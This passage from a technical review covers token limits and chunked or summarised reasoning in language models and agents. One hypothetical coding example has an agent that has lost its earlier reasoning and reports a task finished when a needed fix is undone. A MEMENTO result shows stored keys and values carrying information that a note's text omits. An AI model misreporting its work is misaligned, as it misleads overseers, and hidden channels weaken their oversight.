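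Yen and colleagues varied the output allowance from 8K to 32K tokens, with inputs of 64K and 128K. Scores sometimes rose between 8K and 16K and were flat after that, and on predicting chess moves from 128K of past games they fell slightly. They conclude that more thinking does not help, which was true for these models within that range. But a model that copies out a 128K input would still be far from the end at 32K, so the test doesn't show whether an allowance as long as the input would help. Some of the 128K results are also low because the input and the allowance together exceeded several models' context windows.

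Other failures were unrelated to length. When predicting market movements from a set of numbers, GPT-OSS-120B inferred after two examples that the answer was always the last number in the row and ignored the rest of the input.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers publicly disagreed in 2025 about how to tell a failure of reasoning from a lack of tokens. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, with up to 64,000 tokens for each response. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move. They did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to near zero as more were added. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit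 on the models' reasoning.

Critics answered that the models had run out of space. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counted about 10 tokens per move. The prompt also told the models to include complete move lists in their reasoning, so a model that followed it would write the list at least twice, and the last column allows for that.

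| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 620 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 10,220 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

A 64,000-token limit is too small for 13 disks if the model writes the list of moves once, and too small for 12 if it writes the list twice. Any failure at 13 disks or more is therefore uninformative, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks in their revised version. But the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, where even two lists take about 5,000 tokens.

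Lawsen conceded this in an updated version of the comment. An earlier draft had assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen then argued that the models stop early by choice, and cited an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". In a small trial, several models were asked for a program that solves 15 disks instead of the list of moves, and they produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The trial shows that the models could write down the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could carry it out, since the recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise.

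Shojaee and colleagues base their reply on where the first wrong move occurs. With 10 disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves, and with 8 disks, at around move 40 or 50 of 255. At 10 tokens a move, that is 400 to 1,000 tokens into the list. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, nor did removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output.

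Later tests in which models did not run out of tokens mostly suggest that the limit was not the main cause of their failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each response was short, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens and no response reached that limit. The paper concluded that tokens were not the main constraint.

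*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models the algorithm for a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and had them write the first c moves, with the disks' labels shuffled so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. As c increased, accuracy fell the way it would if small random errors accumulated. One wrong move fails the whole puzzle, so at one error per thousand moves, a model would complete 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures in Apple's tests, though. A model that solves 5 disks 95% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve 8 disks about 66% of the time. The models in those tests did much worse than that, so their errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

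*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats the Tower of Hanoi as a reliability problem and reports solving it with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Listing the moves would take about ten million tokens, too many for a single response.

An 8,192-token window can hold one list of Tower of Hanoi moves for up to 9 disks, or two lists for up to 8, which is almost exactly where the 2025 models began to fail anyway. Someone testing a model on a phone or a small graphics card could not tell from the score alone whether the model had lost track of the moves or run out of tokens.

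### Telling a model its budget

Telling a model how much room it has to reason works poorly for most models. Twist and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking for no more than 8K tokens of reasoning. The share of responses that went over the limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, changed much less for most of the others, and rose for OpenReason-7B. Vaguer requests could be worse. Qwen3-32B lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy when asked to be concise or to consider only the main aspects of the task, but almost none when given the token limit.

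In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its output drifted towards the length the problem seemed to need, and its accuracy was the same at every budget. Models miss these targets partly because they have no running count of their own tokens unless the harness supplies one.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives a token budget to agents that operate apps by writing code. The prompt states the total budget, and after each step the harness reports how many tokens the step used and how many remain. Before each step, the agent has to declare how many tokens it will use. The agent's reasoning and code count toward the budget but the apps' replies don't, so the budget limits output and doesn't keep tool results from filling the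 context window.

A model with a known token budget also has to choose which problems to skip. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) tests this by giving a model three mathematics problems and 1,024 tokens for all of them, and letting it mark a problem as too difficult without working on it. A model that uses 900 tokens on the first problem has only 124 left for the other two, even if they are easier.

Training can shorten traces more reliably than a prompt. Zeng and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to each token with the average for that response. They treated stretches of above-average probability as the core of the reasoning, and during training penalised the other tokens once a response exceeded a length limit. On four sets of mathematics problems, one version of this training cut Qwen-8B's average response from 6,252 tokens to 2,313 and raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3%. Some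 of that gain may come from more responses finishing before the token cap. On the AMC competition problems, one of the four sets, training raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.9%. The untrained model had averaged 6,404 tokens there under a cap of 8,192, so many of its responses had probably hit the cap.

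## Reasoning in short segments with a carried-over summary

A harness can also clear most of a long trace as the model reasons. The model writes a segment, writes a short summary of its progress, and continues from only the question and the summary. By Li and Wang's theorem, the window then only has to be about as long as the memory the problem needs. PENCIL did this with small models that each learned one algorithm, and other researchers have tried it with general reasoning models.

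### Keeping the end of the trace

The simplest record is the last part of the trace itself. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, use it in a procedure they call Delethink. With the settings of their main experiment, it works like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8K tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the program deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace (which may contain a plan) and the last 4K tokens.
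3. The model continues from there for up to 4K more tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model answers or has written five chunks, a total of 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens.

The model carries over only the last 4K tokens it wrote, with no separate summary. It learns to work with them through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Aghajohari and colleagues started from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the traces of its large model R1. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote eight chunked traces. A trace received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, and that reward applied to every chunk in the trace. A first chunk that ended by restating a useful result could therefore be rewarded for a correct answer three chunks later.

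After 1,000 training steps, the model scored higher on AIME and HMMT problems than one trained the same way with a single 24K-token trace. A third model, trained with only 8K tokens in total, scored 5.5% lower, so the later chunks helped. Aghajohari and colleagues then raised the limit to 96K tokens in 23 chunks. After 150 more steps, the model reached 49% on AIME 2024, and its solutions averaged 36K tokens, more than four times the length of a chunk.

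### What the chunks save

Because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a trace of n tokens in one window takes about n²/2 comparisons. If the trace is divided into chunks of C tokens that each start with an empty context, the n/C chunks take C²/2 comparisons each, or nC/2 in total. That is C/n of the attention work, or a quarter for 32K tokens in 8K chunks. Doubling the trace length doubles the work with chunks and quadruples it without them.

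The carry-over reduces the saving. When half of each chunk is old text, every chunk after the first adds only 4K new tokens, and the model has to process the 4K old ones again. The table lists comparisons in millions, with K as 1,000 and the question left out.

| Trace | One window | 8K chunks, nothing carried over | 8K chunks, 4K carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24K | 288 | 96 | 160 |
| 32K | 512 | 128 | 224 |
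| 128K | 8,192 | 512 | 992 |

With the carry-over, a 32K-token trace takes seven chunks and about 44% of the attention work of the same trace without chunking. The rest of the model does the same amount of work for every token, and it processes 56K tokens instead of 32K. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that for the 1.5B model the two effects cancel at about 30K tokens, so chunking a 32K trace saves almost no total arithmetic. At a million tokens, chunking reduces the total to a seventeenth.

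Memory is the better reason to use chunks at 32K. For the eight-billion-parameter model in the first section, the KV cache takes 1 GiB for 8K tokens and 4 GiB for 32K. Smaller caches let a server handle more traces at once. In the 24K training runs, each GPU produced 8,500 tokens per second with chunks and 6,000 without. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with traces averaging about 96K tokens would take 7 months on one H100, a data-centre GPU, with chunks and 27 months without.

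### How short a chunk can be

The R1-Distill models can reason in chunks even without the extra training. Aghajohari and colleagues compared a single trace of up to 32K tokens with Delethink on AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
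|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one trace | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| 1.5B, chunks | 37.2 | 29.5 | 34.6 | 19.9 |
| 7B, one trace | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| 7B, chunks | 64.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| 14B, one trace | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| 14B, chunks | 71.8 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The large gains are all on AIME, mostly in the two smaller models. Longer reasoning very likely accounts for much of them, since the chunked models could keep going long after a single trace would have ended. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model with no more than a chunk of its own text in context behaves as if it had plenty of room left. In line with this, a model trained on single 24K traces gained nearly 4% on AIME 2025 when they ran it in 8K chunks, and less in 16K chunks.

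Extra length alone doesn't help. Lengthening single traces by deleting the model's ending and adding "Wait" lowered the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 24.6%. On one geometry problem, the model found the right answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens. It confirmed that answer after each of the first two forced continuations, then changed it to 15 after the third.

Next they varied the chunk size, always carrying over half a chunk, with total budgets of up to 128K tokens. Chunks of 8K matched or beat the single trace at all three model sizes. Chunks of 4K were the best choice for the 1.5B model on both AIME sets and on LiveCodeBench, but their advantage shrank in the 7B and 14B models, where 8K was usually best or tied. Chunks of 2K rarely came close to the single trace, and caught up only for the 1.5B model on AIME with very large total budgets.

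With 2K chunks, the models almost never finished. Each chunk held about 1K tokens of old text and 1K of new, and the traces continued until the budget ran out. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to the short context and to position numbering that restarts with each chunk, both of which make a model more likely to continue than conclude. With a 24K total budget, the 1.5B model trained in 2K chunks did better than before this training but worse than the models trained in 4K and 8K chunks. The 4K model did only slightly worse than the 8K model.

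These sizes don't suit every model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a native 256K window, needed 16K chunks to match its single trace and fell behind with 8K chunks. It also did better with a larger carry-over, whereas the R1-Distill models in 8K chunks did equally well with carry-overs from 1K to 7K. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that very short chunks might suit phones. Apple's older on-device model has a 4,096-token limit that must also cover the question, so a 4K chunk is slightly too long, and a 2K chunk is in the range where the method fails. An 8K window would easily hold a 4K chunk.

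### Summaries that replace the trace

The end of a trace may contain a useful result or a half-finished check. Instead of carrying that over, *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the model summarise its progress after each segment of reasoning. The next request contains only the question and that summary. Each new summary replaces the previous one, so it has to cover everything so far. The loop ends when the model writes a conclusion rather than a summary, or after ten rounds.

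The model learns this format by imitation. Yan, Shen and colleagues took 220,000 mathematics problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and cut the traces at sentence or paragraph breaks into segments of at most 4K tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, then wrote the summaries. This produced 333,000 training examples, about 1.5 per problem, so at least three quarters of the traces must have fitted into one or two segments. The training data therefore contained few examples of carrying a result through many summaries.

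They still did better than models trained on the same traces uncut. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 32.9% to 44.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.9% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond, although the training data was all mathematics. The 14B model fell slightly on MATH-500, from 93.9% to 93.1%. The 7B model wrote about 13% more tokens than the version trained on uncut traces, so some of its gain may again come from longer reasoning.

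Imitation teaches a model what a summary looks like but gives it no feedback on whether the summary was any use. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, add reinforcement learning for this. If the model takes n rounds out of a maximum of φ, a correct answer earns

reward = 1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

and a wrong answer earns nothing. With a maximum of ten rounds, for instance, a correct answer earns 1 after one round, 0.84 after five and 0.19 after ten. All rounds share the reward, as in Delethink, so a good first summary gets credit for the final answer. On AIME 2024, the method raised a 1.5B model's accuracy by 21%, which was 9% more than reinforcement learning on ordinary long traces achieved. On AIME 2025, it cut the time per answer by 32.8%. *ReSum* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to teach models to summarise as they reason, and reports accuracy gains of 4% with output 18.6%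 shorter.

### Notes that accumulate

In *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the model divides its reasoning into blocks and ends each one with a dense summary called a memento. The program then removes the block from the KV cache but keeps the memento, so the context always contains the question, every memento so far and the current block.

In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and notes averaged 194, so the context still grows with the trace, but about six times more slowly. At those sizes, a 32K window would hold around 160 notes, summarizing more than 180,000 tokens of reasoning. This is an extrapolation, because Kontonis and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 32K tokens.

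The notes were hard to produce. Kontonis and colleagues took 228,000 traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B and used a GPT-5 model to score each sentence break as a stopping point. An algorithm then chose the cuts, and the GPT-5 model wrote a note for each block. A second call graded the notes out of ten, and only 28% of the first drafts scored eight or more. Many had left out formulas or intermediate values. One draft, for a probability problem about a basketball series, included "proposes DP approach" (dynamic programming) but left out the recurrence that the reasoning had set up. After feedback from the grader, 92% passed.

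The models trained on this data in two stages, first with the whole trace visible and then with each finished block hidden. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3 on AIME 2026. The control models trained on the same traces without notes. This training lowered their accuracy slightly, so they are the fairer comparison.

| | Accuracy (%) | Largest KV cache (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 66.8 | 2.41 |
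| 8B, control | 64.7 | 2.59 |
| 8B, Memento | 57.3 | 1.02 |
| 8B, Memento with reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 1.45 |
| 32B, original | 75.2 | 3.24 |
| 32B, control | 74.1 | 3.83 |
| 32B, Memento | 72.6 | 1.67 |

Hiding the blocks lowered the 8B model's score by 7.4 points and the 32B model's by 1.5. The smaller model had mostly become less consistent, because with 64 attempts at each problem it solved nearly the same set as the original model. Reinforcement learning recovered almost all of the single-attempt loss.

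A note's keys and values also carry information that its text does not. The model computes them while the block is still in context, and Memento keeps them after the block is removed. Kontonis and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the 8B model recompute the keys and values of the same notes without the blocks in context. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. They also hid a random five-digit code in a block. The code did not appear in the text of the block's note, but a small network could recover 60 to 70% of the digits from the note's stored keys and values, compared with 10% for guessing.

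This makes Memento hard to use through a hosted service, where a harness can send only text. But the 15-point drop probably overstates what a text-only method would lose, because this model had learned to write notes with the hidden channel available. InftyThink's models never had that channel and still did better than reasoning in a single trace.

### Training only the summariser

The methods described so far change the model that reasons. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) leave that model (the solver) unchanged and train a second one to write the summaries.

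They first show that a long context can hurt even when its contents are irrelevant to the current problem. They asked R1-Distill 1.5B to solve 64 unrelated multiplication problems in order. In one continuous trace, it got 46.9% right overall but fewer than 5% of the last few. Cutting the trace every 2,048 tokens and keeping only the last 256 raised the score to 74.0%. The score was 82.2% with a trained summariser and 87.5% with a rule that stated exactly which problems were done.

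In the main experiments, the solver writes until its current segment reaches 4,096 tokens. The summariser reads all but the last 128 tokens and writes a summary of at most 512. The solver then continues from the question, the summaries and the last 128 tokens verbatim. On mathematics and one of the puzzles, the program keeps only the first summary and the seven latest, which limits the context to 8,192 tokens plus the question, however long the reasoning gets.

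The training signal comes from the solver's own predictions. For each training question, Cao and Xie let the solver reason for 4,096 tokens and then sampled eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. They scored a candidate summary by how well the solver could predict the same continuations from the summary instead of the full trace. For each token, the score is

Δ = log p(token | summary) − log p(token | full trace)

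where both contexts also include the question and the continuation up to that token. Suppose the next token is a number that the solver worked out earlier. If the full trace gives it a probability of 0.8 and a summary without the number gives it 0.1, Δ is about −2.1. If the summary kept the number, Δ is near 0. Positive values count as zero, so that good predictions for some tokens can't make up for bad ones elsewhere. Tokens that the end of the trace could predict by itself get little weight, because otherwise the summariser would learn simply to copy the end.

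The method needs no correct answers. One pass through about 2,500 questions took five to six hours on three H100s for the larger pair of models. However, Cao and Xie trained a separate summariser for each puzzle, so it's unclear how well one summariser would work for many kinds of task.

They compared it with a single trace, an untrained summariser, Delethink and Reasoning Cache, another 2026 method. In Reasoning Cache, the solver makes a series of attempts of up to 16K tokens each and passes a note of at most 2,048 tokens from each attempt to the next. The test used three types of generated puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection: Zebra (a logic puzzle like Einstein's), Sokoban, and Futoshiki (filling in a number grid that has greater-than signs between some squares). The table shows the percentage solved when the solver could write 32K tokens in total.

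| Task and solver | Single trace | Untrained summariser | Reasoning Cache | Delethink | Trained summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 maths problems, 1.5B | 16.1 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| 220 maths problems, 4B | 40.4 | 45.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
| Zebra, 4B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban, 4B | 37.5 | 34.0 | 39.9 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki, 4B | 45.2 | 34.2 | 42.4 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

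On mathematics, most of the gain comes simply from cutting the trace, and training the summariser adds one to two points. Uncut traces often fell into loops, as in Twist and colleagues' coding tests. With the 4B solver, every method that shortened the context nearly eliminated the loops, even simply copying over the latest tokens. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, using an untrained summariser was worse than leaving the trace uncut.

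With 128K tokens in total, the trained summariser's lead over the single trace grew to 8.0 points on mathematics with the 4B solver and 17.2 on Zebra, but was only 5.5 on Sokoban and 2.6 on Futoshiki. Training used only 4K traces with one summary each, whereas a full 128K run involves about 32 summaries. Reasoning Cache beat the trained summariser on two of these tasks, by 4.2 points on mathematics with the 4B solver and 2.6 on Zebra.

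The second model is a drawback for someone with a small graphics card, because its weights added about 8 GB, while the solver's KV cache peaked at about 0.7 GB per problem.

### State that does not survive the cut

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026, conference version) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on crosswords, where the solver needs the words it has already found. In 16K chunks, it got 32.2% of the words right on 7×7 grids, compared with 32.7% in a single trace. On 14×14 grids it got 19.7%, compared with 24.2%, and 8K chunks did worse still. Aghajohari and colleagues say the working state can exceed the carry-over, but a 14×14 grid has only 196 squares, and 8K tokens would hold it several times over. The more likely problem is that an untrained model doesn't write the grid out again before the cut.

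Delethink fails in the same way on Sokoban. Cao and Xie found that the retained text often left out the coordinate system and the goal locations, which the solver had worked out at the start and could hardly recover later. These take a line or two, so a summary can easily include them if the model writing it identifies them as important.

Summaries can also introduce errors. Cao and Xie extracted individual items, such as stated values, from the summaries and checked them against the reasoning. On mathematics with the 4B solver, 29.5% of the items in the summaries were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it before training, and 6.8% were after. Training raised the share of the reasoning's items that the summaries kept only from 22% to 27%, so most of the improvement was in accuracy.

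In an ordinary trace, the model can look back and notice a mistake, but after a cut it has only the summary. In the multiplication test, the untrained summariser sometimes restated the current problem as if it were the whole task, so the solver answered only that problem and stopped. This happened in 8.6% of runs before training and 1.0% after. On Futoshiki, Reasoning Cache sometimes passed on a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated it. In other runs, a later wrong answer replaced an earlier right one. With 128K tokens, Reasoning Cache solved about 41% of the puzzles, but it would have solved 49.9% if it had stopped at its first complete answer.

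Repeatedly rewriting one summary, as InftyThink does, risks gradually losing information. If each rewrite kept a given fact 95% of the time, the fact would have a 66% chance of surviving eight rewrites and a 19% chance of surviving 32. Accumulating notes instead avoids this, but the notes take up more and more of the window.

A solver can sometimes rederive what a summary has lost. Cao and Xie suggest this is why the untrained summariser caught up with the trained one on mathematics with the 4B solver, where the gap fell from 1.6 points at 32K tokens to zero at 128K. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, the untrained summariser was still behind the single trace at 128K.

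## What agents lose when old reasoning and tool results are removed

Unlike a model working alone on a mathematics problem, an agent can recover some lost information because its edits are saved in files and it can often rerun a test or reopen a page. To free up context, a harness can therefore delete old reasoning or tool results and let the agent recover what it needs. Whether this works depends largely on whether the information exists anywhere else.

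### Reasoning between tool calls

A model that does all its reasoning before the first tool call can't react to what the tools return. In interleaved thinking, the model reasons before every call, with the latest tool result in view. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, divides each step t into reasoning rₜ, an action aₜ and a tool result oₜ. If the harness keeps everything, the history H grows like this, where + means adding to the end:

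Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ

If the harness drops old reasoning, the model still reasons at every step, but that reasoning never enters the history:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

MiniMax's term "interleaved thinking" includes sending old reasoning back to the model. *SWE-Edit* (2026), a study of how coding agents edit files, calls this part "preserved thinking".

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to fix a function that returns times in the wrong time zone. At step 3, it searches for code that calls the function and gets one line from each of nine files. It reasons that eight of the files will work after the fix, but that the invoice exporter subtracts an hour to compensate for the bug and will need changing at the end. By step 12, it has fixed the function and the tests pass, though none of them covers the exporter. If the reasoning from step 3 is still in the history, the agent goes on to change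 the exporter. If that reasoning has been removed, the history contains only a search result, some edits and passing tests, and the agent could easily report that it has finished.

Keeping old reasoning takes up space in the context window. *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1,075 tokens of reasoning per step when Qwen3-8B worked on software bugs without seeing its earlier reasoning. Adding that much to each step in the ledger for a 32K window would reduce the number of steps that fit from 13 to 8.

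### Evidence for keeping old reasoning

MiniMax (2025) noticed that many users' software dropped old reasoning, and then published scores for its M2 model with and without that reasoning. Much of the software used OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which had no way to send reasoning back to the model, so developers often dropped it unintentionally.

| Benchmark | Task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
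|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software projects | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 |

MiniMax reports no margins of error and wanted to persuade developers to change their software, but a 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is about 11 of 500 problems and could be noise.

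OpenAI also reports, in its guide to GPT-5, that the score on Tau-Bench Retail, where an agent serves a shop's customers, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% after a switch to its newer Responses interface with earlier reasoning passed on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that when the model loses its reasoning, answers can get worse and the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work.

The reported loss varies a lot between models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, found that GPT-5-Codex performed 30% worse on Cursor's own tests without its reasoning traces. It compares this with a 3% loss that OpenAI measured for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between models may not explain all of the gap. Cursor says that agents without their earlier reasoning typically forget subgoals, call tools in the wrong order and repeat derivations.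 It now has an alert for missing reasoning.

In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted too much old reasoning from some users' sessions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cached history would have expired by then, so a shorter history would be cheaper to process. But the bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving the model with only its latest block of reasoning. Users complained that the model was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the history and caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

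The harm can't be measured from these complaints, because Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort for part of that time. But they show why a single deletion differs from a deletion at every turn. After a single deletion, the model can build up a new record of its plans, but here it lost each new record too.

### An agent that scored higher without it

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got the opposite result with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used 80 long agent tasks from WorkBuddyBench, 20 each from coding, office work, security and the web. In one version, they deleted the model's reasoning after every step but kept its actions and the tool results. In another, they deleted a random 5% of the reasoning tokens.

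| | Code | Office | Security | Web | Average | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning kept | 69.1 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 62.7 | 3.00M |
| Random 5% deleted | 59.8 | 81.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 1.40M |
| All old reasoning deleted | 69.2 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 1.11M |

Deleting everything raised the average by 9 points, but almost two thirds of that gain came from the security tasks. Deleting only 5% of the reasoning raised the security score by 20 points, so the amount removed can't be the main cause of the gain. Something about the untouched history probably held the model back on those tasks in particular.

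The gain on web tasks is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues' method deletes reasoning selectively. A second, smaller model scores each paragraph by how predictable its text is, and the harness replaces the most predictable 80% with a short placeholder. This method gained 19.5 points on the 20 web tasks but lost 2.2 on all 70 web tasks in the benchmark. Across all 260 tasks the average rose from 69.9 to 71.8, but security again accounts for the whole gain. On the other 200 tasks, the average works out to 76.5 with full reasoning and 72.1 with the selective method. These results are weak evidence that removing old reasoning improves an agent. It is safer to conclude that this agent could lose its old reasoning with little harm to its coding and office work.

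Total input did not fall steadily as Wang and colleagues deleted more reasoning. Deleting 10% of the reasoning at random cut total input by 60.5%, deleting 20% cut it by 44.0%, and deleting all of it cut it by 63.6%. They call this effect trajectory amplification. A deletion changes what the model reads before its next action, so it may open a different file, get a different result and finish in more steps or fewer. Each request repeats the history, so the number of steps strongly affects total input. If the history grows by 1,800 tokens per step, a run of 60 steps takes in about 3.2 million tokens and a run of 40 steps takes in about 1.4 million, less than half as much.

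Randomness could explain part of this pattern. The model sampled at a temperature of 1, so two runs with identical histories would also have diverged.

Wang and colleagues also ran smaller tests that control for this better. They froze a task partway through and continued it with different parts of the reasoning missing. In an office task, the agent scored 0.87 both with all its reasoning and with only the latest block. It scored 0.76 without the latest block and 0.67 without any reasoning (0.81 in another set of runs).

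In a test that began after the agent had saved its code to disk, the agent scored 0.76 whether its earlier reasoning was cleared or kept. But it wrote 3,222 tokens of new reasoning when the earlier reasoning was cleared, compared with 1,289 when it was kept. The extra tokens used up some of the space that the deletion had freed, which matters in a short window but isn't reflected in the score.

They also examined 265 moments in runs on 31 tasks and checked whether a plan or conclusion existed only in the reasoning. When it did, the agent later had to replan, reason further or work something out again 67.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% when the information was also in a file, a tool result or another record. The gap shrank to about 20 percentage points when they compared moments within the same task, with a confidence interval from 1 to 37.

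### Why the results differ

In MiniMax's tests, removing old reasoning lowered MiniMax-M2's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 2.2 points, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it left DeepSeek's coding score unchanged. In both cases, the agent could reread its edits in the files. MiniMax-M2's largest losses were in customer service and web search, where agents save fewer of their conclusions in files. A search agent that has ruled out six candidates may have recorded the reasons only in its reasoning.

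Training probably matters too. A model trained with its earlier reasoning in view may come to depend on it, which would fit the large loss for GPT-5-Codex. But this doesn't always happen. DeepSeek V4 Flash normally keeps its earlier reasoning when calling tools (*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, 2026), yet it did well without that reasoning in Wang and colleagues' tests.

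The same paper tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations where the model pursues a goal, such as persuading someone to donate. Keeping old reasoning lowered the average score in three of the four settings and raised it a little in the fourth, bargaining. Old reasoning may add less here because the conversation history already contains everything both sides have said.

Task length also matters, and two studies of the same small model suggest how. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. Keeping old reasoning improved scores by about 3 to 5%. That is only slightly more than the 3% variation possible between random seeds, although they averaged over three seeds. The format of the history had a larger effect: putting it all into one user message,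 instead of using the model's own conversation format, lowered scores by 6 to 8%.

Lian and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 65,536 tokens. It solved 12.4% of the problems when all its reasoning was kept and 15.8% when old reasoning was dropped. It took 26 steps on average with its reasoning kept and 16 with old reasoning dropped. At around 1,000 tokens a step, 26 steps of reasoning would fill about 40% of the limit. They blame the long context and also suspect the way Qwen3 was trained. Since both studies used the same model, its training can't explain by itself why keeping reasoning helped in one and hurt in the other. The more likely reason is that old reasoning filled too much of the context, though the two benchmarks differ in more than length.

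If so, an agent in a short window should keep its recent reasoning and shorten the rest. Lian and colleagues built an agent that keeps the reasoning from the last two to five steps in full and replaces older reasoning with a digest written at the time, which averaged 27 tokens in the final version. All actions and tool results stay in the history. After training, Qwen3-8B solved 24.1% of the problems this way, and its reasoning per step fell from about 1,075 tokens to 820. The digests may explain only part of this result, because the training data also contained more detailed reasoning than the data for the comparison models. The office test also supports this design, since the latest block of reasoning helped as much as all of it.

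### Masking old tool results

Deleting tool results usually frees more room than deleting reasoning. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, a study from the software company JetBrains, found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of their coding agent. They tested observation masking, which replaces old tool results with a placeholder and keeps all the reasoning and tool calls. At step t, with a masking window of M steps, the model sees for each earlier step i:

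- the full tool result, if i ≥ t − M
- a placeholder, if i < t − M

At step 25 with M = 10, for example, the context still contains the results of steps 15 to 24, but each earlier result has been replaced by a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity."

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with M = 10 and up to 250 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the cost per problem.

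| Model | Full history | Masked | Cost, full history | Cost, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | $1.12 | $0.55 |
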